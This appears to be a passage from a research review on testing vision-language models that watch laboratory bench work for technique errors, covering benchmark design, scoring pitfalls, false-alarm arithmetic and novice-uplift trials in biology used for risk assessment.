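| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

All five models did best when they judged a correct description without the picture, so most of their errors came from misreading the scene rather than from a lack of safety knowledge. Having the models write a graph first raised the scores of the three weaker ones by 8 to 10 points but didn't help the Gemini models.

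Results with the supplied graphs may overstate what a perfect description of a real bench would achieve, because the graphs contain only the objects that matter to the scenario and so direct the model's attention to them. The Gemini models' lead also warrants caution. Gemini 3 Pro was used to select the generated pictures that matched their graphs well enough to keep, so the test favours pictures it can read.

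Chakraborty and colleagues then trained small models to write a graph before giving an answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded the right format and the right verdict, and a second training signal directed the model's attention to the relevant part of the image. With both, Qwen3.5-2B's F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.81. The reward and graph format alone brought it to 0.78, so the attention signal added little. It helped the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B much more, raising its score from 0.47 to 0.71.

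The improvement partly carried over to real photographs. On 21 images from the web, 13 of them showing hazards, Qwen3.5-2B went from finding one hazardous scene to seven, with no false alarms. That is encouraging for a model trained only on generated pictures, but the test was very small and the model still missed six of the 13 hazardous scenes.

None of the rewards depended on whether the graph was accurate. A model could therefore reach the right verdict while writing a partly invented graph, so the graph isn't a reliable record of what happened. The images are also stills. To assess technique, software would need a new graph every fraction of a second, and it would have to detect that "tip: inside dish" came before "tip: inside bottle" with no tip change between them.

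### Evidence from another camera or a sensor

Training and text can't recover a movement that the camera didn't capture. A second view can help, but the gain may be small. In the EgoExoMem tests of everyday activities, it added only about three points to the score from the head camera alone.

For some mistakes, a different kind of measurement would be more useful than another picture. An extra 50 microlitres of medium is almost invisible in a dish, but it adds about 50 milligrams, which a laboratory balance can easily detect. Airflow in a safety cabinet can disturb a sensitive balance, so the laboratory would have to check that the reading stays steady enough. A position sensor on the pipette's plunger could show whether the worker pressed past the first stop before drawing up the liquid, even when a thumb hides the plunger.

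## How to test error detection without human learners

Researchers can also use readings from a balance or a plunger sensor as the answer key for a test in which the model only watches. The model reports any errors it sees in recordings of finished work, and nobody acts on its reports. The results of a human trial, which measures how well people perform laboratory tasks with and without AI help, depend on the worker's skill and willingness to take advice as well as the model's perception. A test on recordings isolates the model's perception. Researchers can repeat it on each new model, as long as they keep the videos private so that no model trains on them.

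### Filming the same task done well and badly

The recordings should show the same people doing the same task correctly and incorrectly, at the same bench and with the same cameras. If one person performs all the correct runs and another performs all the faulty ones, a model can tell the two sets apart by something like the lab coat rather than by technique.

Researchers can use a script to ensure that a step is skipped. The worker follows instructions that leave out the tip change, and an observer confirms that it didn't happen. A script is less reliable for volume errors, because a worker who tries to draw too much may still deliver the right amount. Researchers can check the volume by weighing the dish, since 500 microlitres of water should add about 500 milligrams. To check whether the tip touched the outside of a bottle's neck, they could put a harmless fluorescent dye there and inspect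 the tip under ultraviolet light afterwards.

Each run needs separate labels for the movement and the result. Pressing the plunger past the first stop before drawing liquid in forward pipetting is an execution error even if the volume is acceptable. A model that reports this error shouldn't lose points because the balance reads the expected 500 milligrams.

Some real errors may be invisible in the footage. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) audited four sets of videos with labelled mistakes. In one, the cooking collection CaptainCook4D, some steps differ only in whether the cook adds a third or half a teaspoon of salt, and even a person often can't tell which from the video. A test should separate such cases from the rest, since results on them reflect the camera's limits more than the model's.

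The researchers must also remove clues that give away the errors. They should remove the sound, because a worker may sigh or comment after a mistake, and give the files neutral names in random order. They should also check the picture for clues. Some EgoPER cooking videos show people reading a script on a screen, which would give away a staged mistake if they checked the script just before making it. Video length can be a clue too. According to *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, each test video in two older benchmarks ends at the first procedural error. A model could learn to expect an error at the end, and the test can't show whether the model keeps following the work after an error.

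### Clips that differ in one movement

The strictest comparison uses pairs of clips, like those in the TimeBlind test of everyday events. A worker films the medium transfer twice, changing the tip in only one clip, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

*TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with 350 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair end with identical footage and come with the same question and answer options, but the earlier events differ, and so does the right answer. Detecting a reused pipette tip poses the same problem, because only the earlier footage shows whether the tip is new.

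The researchers split the pair score into two parts:

pair score = share of pairs with two different answers × share of those pairs with both answers right

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash gave different answers for the two histories in 89.1% of pairs and was right on both in 93.0% of those, for a pair score of 82.9%. Its real-time version scored only 49.1%, mainly because it gave different answers in just 57.1% of pairs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which received each complete video, scored 91.4%. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

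Yang and colleagues checked that the answers depended on the right evidence by covering the part of the picture that showed it. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's score fell to 12.0%, while covering an equal area elsewhere changed no model's score by more than 3.4 points. A laboratory could likewise cover the tip box and waste container. If the model still reports the tip change correctly, it must be getting the answer from something else.

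Half of these videos last 41 seconds or less, and they don't show pipetting. Gemini 4 Argon's score is good evidence that a current model can remember an event it saw recently, but a tip change at the bench may be harder to see.

### What a model can guess without the video

Every score should be reported with a text-only baseline. The ExpVid results without frames showed how much a model can infer from laboratory questions alone. In 35 of the 115 benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, models that saw no frames also scored close to a model with the full video. The share was 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. The researchers suggest that newer benchmarks are easier to guess because language models helped write the questions.

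A single untrained model may miss some clues in the text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on some of a benchmark's questions, without images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and distance, this raised the text-only score of a small Qwen model by 17.9 points. In a test of laboratory technique, the training might reveal that "the worker reused the tip" is correct almost every time it appears as an option.

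Adding an option such as "the video doesn't show this" makes guessing harder only if that option is sometimes wrong. In an existing benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a group of 186 questions for which "Unable to answer" was always correct. DeepSeek-Flash scored 88.7% on them without any video but 52.7% with 64 frames.

*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) describes a better-balanced way to build training data. The researchers used each question twice, once with its own frames and once with frames from an unrelated clip. In the second case, the right answer was that the visual evidence was insufficient. A bench test could use the same question about a tip change with two clips, one of which never shows the tip box.

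Other controls give the model a single frame, or all the frames in random order. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran the relevant tests, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling. If shuffling makes so little difference in a test of pipetting, the test is a poor measure of how well the model perceives movement.

### What each answer format hides

| Format | Example of an answer | What a good score can hide |
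|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Option C, "the worker reused the tip" | Guessing, and false alarms if every question assumes an error |
| Open description | "The worker may have contaminated the medium" | Vague claims, and a failure to find the moment |
| Time-stamped alarms | "01:42, used tip entered the medium bottle" | Lucky timing, and constant alarms if nobody counts the false ones |

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, but the order of the options can affect the answer. When Song and colleagues rearranged the options, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on a median of 37% of questions. A question can also direct the model to the mistake. In *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of industrial work videos, models scored higher when the prompt named the particular mistake to look for, a hint that a supervisor watching a novice doesn't get.

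Open descriptions give a model no answer options to choose from, but it can still write a plausible answer without finding the evidence. In *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos*, Guo and Kong (2025) asked 13 models to answer questions and mark the part of the video that supported each answer. The answers were often plausible, but the marked parts generally overlapped with the correct ones by less than 45%. Yes-or-no answers can hide the same weakness. In Wang and colleagues' robot tests, the untrained model detected failures far more often than it found the right frame.

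Raising time-stamped alarms is the task closest to what a bench assistant would do. It still needs a strict scoring rule, because Chen's timer beat published systems without using the video. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a test of assistants that speak up during first-person video, one model caught 79.5% of the relevant moments in one task. But almost all the models had a precision below 10%, so more than nine in ten of their notifications were wrong.

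The scoring rule should specify how early or late an alarm may be. For *DIVE* (2026), a test of live interaction, annotators marked the moment each mistake first became visible. An alarm before that moment is a guess, even if a mistake follows. The rule should also count each alarm for only one error and require the model to name the error type.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Two experts may disagree about whether a worker made a mistake, so at least two should label each recording independently. The share of steps on which they agree is misleading when errors are rare. If both experts mark 10% of steps as faulty, but choose them at random, they will agree on 82% of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

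kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts agree on 90% of steps and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Experts can also agree with each other but not with the existing labels. Loginova and Keller had five people judge whether the labelled mistakes in 25 videos from each of four collections would affect the outcome if left uncorrected. In EgoPER, they judged that only 51% would. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In the other three collections, the share of such mistakes was 65% to 74%.

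A model that reported every consequential mistake in those EgoPER videos and no harmless variations would therefore appear to miss about half the errors. Loginova and Keller use the audit to support their own method for producing mistake videos, but the problem is real. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* describes a cook who pours water into a cup and then into the bowl. The researchers' model treated this as one correct step, but the labels marked it as mistakes.

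A bench test can avoid some of this by giving both the annotators and the model the laboratory's own protocol. The labels should also distinguish between departures from the protocol and errors likely to affect the result. For example, opening the dish slightly early departs from the protocol but may not harm the cells.

An expert baseline then shows how much a person can see in the same footage. The experts should be bench scientists who get the same views, image size, frames and chance to rewatch as the model. People solved 88.3% of the TwinPast pairs when they could replay the videos, but 65.4% when they watched once and answered at the moment the question was asked. Gemini 4 Argon solved 91.4%, which is 3.1 points above the first figure and 26 points above the second, so how impressive the model looks depends largely on how people viewed the videos.

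### Using a model as judge

Open descriptions need a grader, and many researchers use a language model because it is fast and cheap. CREOLab let each model grade its own descriptions, which is particularly risky. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that model judges recognise and favour their own writing. It also cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that had little relation to human raters' scores.

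*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on a larger scale. Raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. A judge could give the same verdict every time and still strongly favour an answer because of its position. Some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that grades essays well may do badly with laboratory errors.

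Agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same biases. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), three judges graded 27,875 claims about films, and kappa for each pair was between 0.71 and 0.78. The two judges from OpenAI agreed with each other most.

Comparing the judge with human annotators is more useful, but the sample must include enough correct answers. The judge in *Moment-Video* agreed with each of three annotators on about 97% of 764 answers, but most of those answers were wrong, which made agreement easier. The F1 score for answers marked correct was 89% to 91%, which is still good and gives a better idea of how often the judge would wrongly give or refuse credit.

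A laboratory test can avoid most of the problem by asking for a time and an error code instead of a paragraph. A simple program can then compare the answer with the key. If the test does need a judge, the researchers should include a deliberately vague answer for every video, such as "the worker may have breached sterile technique", and treat the judge as too lenient if it gives that answer credit.

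### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

Three measures describe how well a model detects errors:

sensitivity = real errors reported ÷ all real errors

false-alarm rate = correct steps reported as errors ÷ all correct steps

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

Suppose a model checks 100 steps, two of which contain an error. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it catches 1.8 errors on average and wrongly flags 9.8 of the 98 correct steps as errors. Only 1.8 of its 11.6 alarms, or about 16%, are right.

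Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, even when the model doesn't change. In the table, sensitivity is always 90% and the false-alarm rate is always 10%.

| Faulty steps in 100 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 37 | 33.3 | 6.3 | 84% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |

The second row matches the EgoPER videos that Loginova and Keller sampled, where 37% of steps had a labelled mistake. In a careful laboratory with two errors in 100 steps, a model with 84% precision on such videos could be wrong five out of six times that it flags an error. To reach 50% precision in that laboratory, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%.

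Accuracy hides this problem because it favors models that don't flag errors. The model in the example is 90% accurate, while one that never flagged an error would be 98% accurate.

*Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* reports that an untrained Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.7% accuracy on EgoPER videos. The test had 621 correct segments and 73 faulty ones, so a model that never reported an error would have scored about 89%. Qwen's F1 score, averaged over the correct and faulty classes, was 8.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's tendency to call segments correct. But a model that called every segment correct and placed each one at the right time would have an average F1 of about 47%, so the untrained model must also have failed to locate most of the steps.

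The model also caught every skipped step, but only because the software counts any step it never detects as skipped. Its list of skipped steps overlapped with the correct list by only 8.3%.

The researchers then trained the model on EgoPER videos that included mistakes, which raised its accuracy to 97.8% and its F1 score to 84.1%. It found 28 of the 33 steps that a cook did differently from the instructions, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon. It found only 11 of the 19 slips, in which the action failed, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl.

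The same test shows why it is essential to include videos without mistakes. On the 25 videos with mistakes, 13 of the trained model's 14 reports of unnecessary extra steps were right. On 33 videos without mistakes, the model made six more such reports, all false, which lowered its overall precision from 93% to 65%.

Larger models can detect some errors without special training if they see the whole video. In the study of untrained VLMs, Qwen3.5-397B averaged an F1 score of 41.0% on EgoPER, compared with 39.0% for the best specially trained detector. It scored only 17.9% on CaptainCook4D, which has 24 recipes to EgoPER's five.

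A laboratory may want to accept more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms, and for that it needs a confidence score as well as a verdict. Asking Qwen for its confidence didn't work well, so the researchers had it answer repeatedly and counted how often it reported an error. With ten repeats, the probability that a faulty moment scored higher than a correct one rose from about 61% to 67%, compared with 50% for random scores. At that level, a laboratory can't remove many false alarms without also missing real errors.

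### A half-hour live session

A live assistant makes many more decisions than there are steps. In a 30-minute session split into 5-second windows, the model makes 360 decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per window, it would raise about seven false alarms in a faultless session, or roughly one every four minutes. If the windows were independent, only about one faultless session in 1,400 would have no false alarms.

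If two windows contain an error and the model catches 90% of such errors, it will raise on average 1.8 correct alarms and 7.2 false ones, so about 20% of its alarms will be correct. To average at most one false alarm per session, the model would need a false-alarm rate below 0.3% per window. Chen's trained model had a false-alarm rate of 7.3% per check on cooking videos.

In practice, false alarms often come in groups, because a confusing hand position may last for several windows. Software can merge neighbouring alarms, but the researchers should choose the merging rule before they see the results. A 2% false alarm rate per window also produces twice as many false alarms with 2.5-second windows as with 5-second windows, so false alarms per hour of correct work is a better measure for comparing systems.

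*PROVIA* (2026) describes a mistake detector for first-person video and tests it with a limit on false alarms per minute of correct work. The researchers set each threshold on separate validation videos. The table shows the share of mistakes the detector caught in HoloAssist, a collection of assembly and other manual tasks, when an alarm counted only toward a mistake in the same part of the video.

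| Permitted false alarms per minute | In a 30-minute session | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 9.0% |
| 1.0 | 30 | 15.1% |

None of the other methods in the comparison did better on these videos. The results show how low sensitivity can be once a test limits false alarms, but not how a general model such as GPT-6 Astra would perform.

### Staged errors and natural ones

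Researchers can stage errors to collect enough examples of each type. A model that catches 18 of 20 errors has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. If two steps in 100 go wrong naturally, a laboratory would have to film about 5,000 steps to collect 100 errors, and many more to collect 100 of each type.

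But staged errors may be easier to see than real ones. Loginova and Keller's annotators rated from 1 to 5 how easy each mistake would be to overlook, and the averages for the four collections were only 1.6 to 2.3. The annotators saw the mistakes already marked beside a correct run, which probably made them seem more obvious. They also rated how natural each mistake looked, and EgoPER averaged 2.7 out of 5. A cook who is acting may pause before the mistake or exaggerate it, and a model could respond to those cues instead of the mistake itself.

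Researchers can reduce this by arranging errors that the worker doesn't know about. The worker would agree to take part in such a test and would use water in place of samples. A colleague could set the pipette to 550 microlitres beforehand, or produce an omission by deleting a line from the worker's copy of the protocol but leaving it in the model's copy. The worker would then behave normally while making an error that the researchers know about.

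Software can also generate videos of mistakes. Loginova and Keller used language models and video generators to add 102 mistakes to 50 recorded activities, and annotators judged 89% of the mistakes in one version to be consequential. This works for visible mistakes such as spilled coffee, but a generated video of pipetting contains no real liquid that could be weighed to check the volume. A model might also detect the editing instead of the mistake, so a fair test would need generated clips of correct work too.

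Natural recordings have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. For example, EgoOops, a collection that includes laboratory-style experiments, has small unplanned deviations in videos that were meant to be correct. A model that notices these could lose points for false alarms, as with the unlabelled mistakes in LabSuperVision, so experts should review every alarm raised on ordinary work before counting it as false.

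The most practical design combines staged errors with many hours of ordinary work. The staged errors are used to measure sensitivity to each type of mistake, and the ordinary work is used to measure the false-alarm rate. Three hours of correct work without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the model averages less than one an hour. The ordinary footage also shows how often errors occur in practice, which researchers need to know to calculate the model's precision in a working laboratory.

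## What trials with novices show about perception, and what they cannot

A model that detects mistakes well in recordings may still do little for a person at the bench, because detection is only one of several things that must go right for AI help to raise the number of people who succeed in a human trial.

### Five links between a mistake and a better result

Suppose a novice is about to put a used pipette tip back into the medium bottle. A live assistant prevents the contamination only if the tip's earlier use was visible on camera, the model notices the reuse, its advice is right, the advice arrives before the tip enters the bottle, and the novice follows it correctly. The table applies these conditions in order to 100 mistakes for two invented assistants. Each percentage is the share of the remaining mistakes that meet the condition.

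| Link | Assistant A | Mistakes left | Assistant B | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows the mistake | 80% | 80 | 80% | 80 |
| The model notices it | 90% | 72 | 50% | 40 |
| The advice is right | 70% | 50 | 90% | 36 |
| The advice arrives in time | 40% | 20 | 80% | 29 |
| The person acts on it correctly | 70% | 14 | 80% | 23 |

Assistant A detects nearly twice as many mistakes as Assistant B but prevents far fewer. B would do better in a trial, so anyone who used the trial to measure perception would wrongly rank B above A.

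Preventing some mistakes can have only a small effect on how many novices complete a task. Suppose a task has five critical steps and a novice gets each one right 60% of the time. Without help, 7.8% of novices complete the task. If Assistant A prevents 14% of the mistakes, each step goes right about 66% of the time and 12.2% complete the task. With 77 people in each group, a trial would find a statistically significant benefit less than a quarter of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Finding a significant benefit 80% of the time would require about 570 people in each group.

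This calculation also ignores false alarms. If false alarms lead the novice to spoil 5% of the steps that would have gone right, the completion rate with Assistant A falls to 9.6%, which removes more than half of the benefit. A null result (no statistically significant difference between the groups) is therefore compatible with very good perception. A positive result doesn't prove good perception either, because a model can help a novice by explaining the protocol without seeing anything.

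The steps after perception cannot be taken for granted, and even the first step can fail when the viewer is an expert. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which physicians remotely guided ambulance crews wearing camera glasses. Shared visual attention averaged only 55.6%, and missed views affected how well the teams worked together.

Good advice also requires more than recognising what is in the picture. The eight models tested in *LabOPBench* scored between 28.8% and 45.8% on its 756 questions about laboratory decisions. On a subset of 100 questions, the strongest models beat undergraduates on average but not people with PhD-level training.

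Whether a person acts on a warning depends partly on how the assistant gives it. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI help with physical laboratory work, mostly wanted an assistant that stays in the background and steps in when a serious mistake is imminent. One suggested a flashing light, and another wanted to set the threshold for interruptions so that the assistant wouldn't speak up every 30 seconds. If an assistant ignores such preferences, users may stop paying attention to it and miss an important warning.

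### The Los Alamos pilot and the red button

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried live video with novices and then dropped it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers in the design stage used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, sound and text. The researchers had expected untrained people to respond better to spoken and visual instructions than to written ones.

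Most volunteers found this version distracting and ended up relying on the text. Some said the model interrupted with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble placing the camera to show their work space. The volunteers had only general instructions on using the system, so practice might have solved some of these problems.

The model also invented features of the equipment, frequently telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers called this the "red-button" problem. The model may have misread the image, the camera may not have shown the controls, or the model may have described a typical machine without using the image. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a better camera position would fix only the second.

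For the main comparison, the researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which participants prompted in writing. They encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web before writing a long answer. This seemed to solve the red-button problem, perhaps because the model could look up the equipment. But participants said the answers were often too detailed, and reading them slowed the work.

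Ten laboratory employees with no bench biology experience took part. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days, they had to insert a small ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to make a particular protein. Each person could try twice.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the work on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
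| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Seven people completed the work within two attempts, and if ChatGPT had made no difference, the ChatGPT group would still have included at least four of them half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices could do with only the model or the internet.

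The main comparison used text, so it did not test perception. The early sessions used live video, but they had no comparison group and produced observations rather than scores. They are still useful evidence about the other links, because interruptions and a badly placed camera can keep a model from helping even if it perceives video well. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential for the AI assistants that would help unskilled people most.

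### What participants showed the models in the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run in summer 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks, 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They worked without human guidance on tasks such as pipetting, growing cells and assembling DNA.

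The study supplied laptops and smartphones, and participants could send pictures to the models. Before they were assigned to groups, all participants received four hours of training in using AI, including the models' vision tools. The published measure of visual input is the number of images each person uploaded, so the trial tested models with still pictures that novices chose to send, not with continuous video.

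About 60% of the AI group uploaded at least one image. This figure leaves out images sent to Anthropic's Claude models, because the exported Claude data didn't include files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the text the group's models processed, so some of the other 40% may have uploaded images there.

People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. For each increase of one standard deviation in uploads, the odds of success changed by a factor of 0.95 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52), a range that includes both moderate benefit and moderate harm. Participants also decided when to upload images, and those whose cells were dying had more reason to do so, which could hide the benefit of even a very helpful vision tool.

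Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills such as aseptic technique better than written exchanges do. This is evidence that novices benefit from watching an expert work, but it doesn't show how much they would benefit from having a model watch them. A coach could combine the two by noticing a mistake and then playing a clip of the correct movement.

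The results for hand skills illustrate how little a trial reveals about perception. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 82% of the AI group passed the pipetting test, compared with 78% of the internet group. Those who passed needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Any real advantage could have come entirely from written advice on what to do next.

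More than half of the internet group kept cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer without AI help. Hong and colleagues had expected fewer to succeed, because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to judge cell health. If many novices can learn these skills from videos and repeated attempts, a model that watches their hands has fewer failures to prevent, though it might still save them time.

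The trial's main measure was success at three core tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus but used low-risk materials. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. At such low rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, as people used them then, but it provides hardly any evidence about what those models could perceive.

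### Wrong advice on a step that needed no hands

An analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND has weakened one interpretation of the result, that AI models could supply knowledge but not hand skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, which starts with a planning step on the computer.

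The original data overstated how many people in the AI group had planned correctly. 56 people appeared to have done so because the materials they requested included the right ones, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which had suggested that most failed at the bench.

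Twelve successes among 29 people is 41%, about twice the original rate. Some of the failures therefore came from the planning step, where the models often gave wrong advice. A model watching the bench with perfect vision would not have prevented those failures, because a participant can carry out a wrong plan with flawless technique.

The 41% isn't a clean measure of hand skill either. The people who planned correctly may have been more careful or able than the rest, and those with the wrong plan might also have failed at the bench. Seventeen of the 29 who planned correctly still didn't succeed, so practical difficulties probably remained. But the reanalysis does rule out attributing the whole result to a lack of hand skill.

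Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with these models might therefore show a larger benefit even if they perceive bench work no better than the old ones.

### Live coaching without a record of what the model saw

No trial published up to December 2026 seems to have both coached novices at a biology bench through live video and scored what the model perceived during the coaching, though two projects come close.

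The developers of the LabOS glasses have tested them with junior scientists in a procedure that raises the amount of a protein in cells. Scientific American reported that after a week of training with the system, the juniors' results were virtually indistinguishable from those of experts, and Le Cong, who co-leads the project, told the magazine they were identical. The article gives no results for juniors who trained for a week without the glasses, so the improvement could have come from the practice or the on-screen protocol. It also omits how many mistakes the juniors made and how many the model caught.

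*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) has a better comparison but a different setting. It tested APEX, a system that gives people guidance through a mixed-reality headset, in a cleanroom for making very small devices. It compared novices' progress with and without guidance in a process that spreads a thin film by spinning. In another process, which etches surfaces with reactive gas, a novice using APEX performed about as well as an expert within a single session. The progress curves show how much of the process people had completed over time, so they combine the effects of instructions, perception and timing. The movements also differ from those in cell culture.

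Recording the missing information is feasible. *Towards Effective Human in the Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, 2025) presents a collection of sessions in which an AI guided people through physical tasks, with synchronised video from head-worn and fixed cameras. It evaluates the guidance, how well people carried out the tasks, their experience and what they learned. A laboratory trial could record the same things, plus the exact frames the model received and the time of every message. Experts could then mark the real mistakes and find the step at which each correction failed.

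A trial could also separate the links by comparing three groups. One would use the assistant with the camera off, and another with the camera on. For the third, a human expert would watch the same video and send warnings through the same display. The difference between the first two groups would show what the model's use of video adds. If the expert's warnings helped no more than the model's, better perception alone would be unlikely to improve the results, and the researchers should look at the camera, the delay or the display.

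### Which kind of test should guide judgements of risk

The case for human trials is that they measure what people can actually do. A co-author of the Active Site trial suggests in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that trials may be "first among equals" as a source of evidence. Models were already beating experts on most biology question sets, so those scores could no longer rule out a risk. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several of them lowered their estimates of current risk.

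Tests with images had also given more alarming results than the Active Site trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on questions that combined text with pictures of problems a novice might meet, such as a contaminated culture or an unclear instrument reading. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025. The Active Site trial ran that same summer and found no clear overall benefit.

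The two findings are compatible because the image questions supply a relevant picture and a sensible query, whereas a novice in a real laboratory first has to realise that something is wrong, take a usable photograph and ask about it. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its studies who interacted more with a model during the experiment were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind in cell culture. Neither comparison randomised how much people used the model, so both results could reflect differences between the people who chose to use it more and those who chose to use it less.

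Testing the model directly is faster than running a trial. Active Site's trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while participants were still working. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Another reason to test directly is that, as METR's author points out, a trial measures the model and the participants' ability to use it at the same time. It could therefore underestimate how much the same model would help people with more practice or a better interface, such as a camera that needs no setup.

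Cost is a smaller obstacle to these trials than the shortage of people who can run them well. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the author's estimates of about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology question sets.

Research on hacking shows that a null result can quickly become outdated. An earlier RAND trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI help with offensive cyber tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tested AI agents directly and concluded that the systems of April 2026 made such skills much more widely available than those of 2025. The comparison with biology is imperfect, because an agent can carry out a hacking task by itself, while a model that watches lab work still depends on a person to do it.

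Trials appear to influence expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the Active Site result. The forecasters also saw one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing, and closer agreement doesn't mean the estimates are accurate.

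Tests on recordings and trials with novices support different conclusions about coaching by video. If a current model misses most mistakes in clear recordings, it is unlikely to correct many of them live, and establishing that doesn't require an eight-week trial. If it catches most of them, only a trial can show whether novices do better work as a result. A null result from a trial that used text and occasional photographs can't show whether a model catches mistakes on video or whether coaching by video helps novices.

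The disagreement is partly about timing, and both sides propose ways to combine the methods. METR's author proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests predict real performance, provided that developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those moments into tests with video, sound and text. Recordings of novices holding a pipette wrongly or searching for a red button could then be used to test every new model without recruiting another 153 people.
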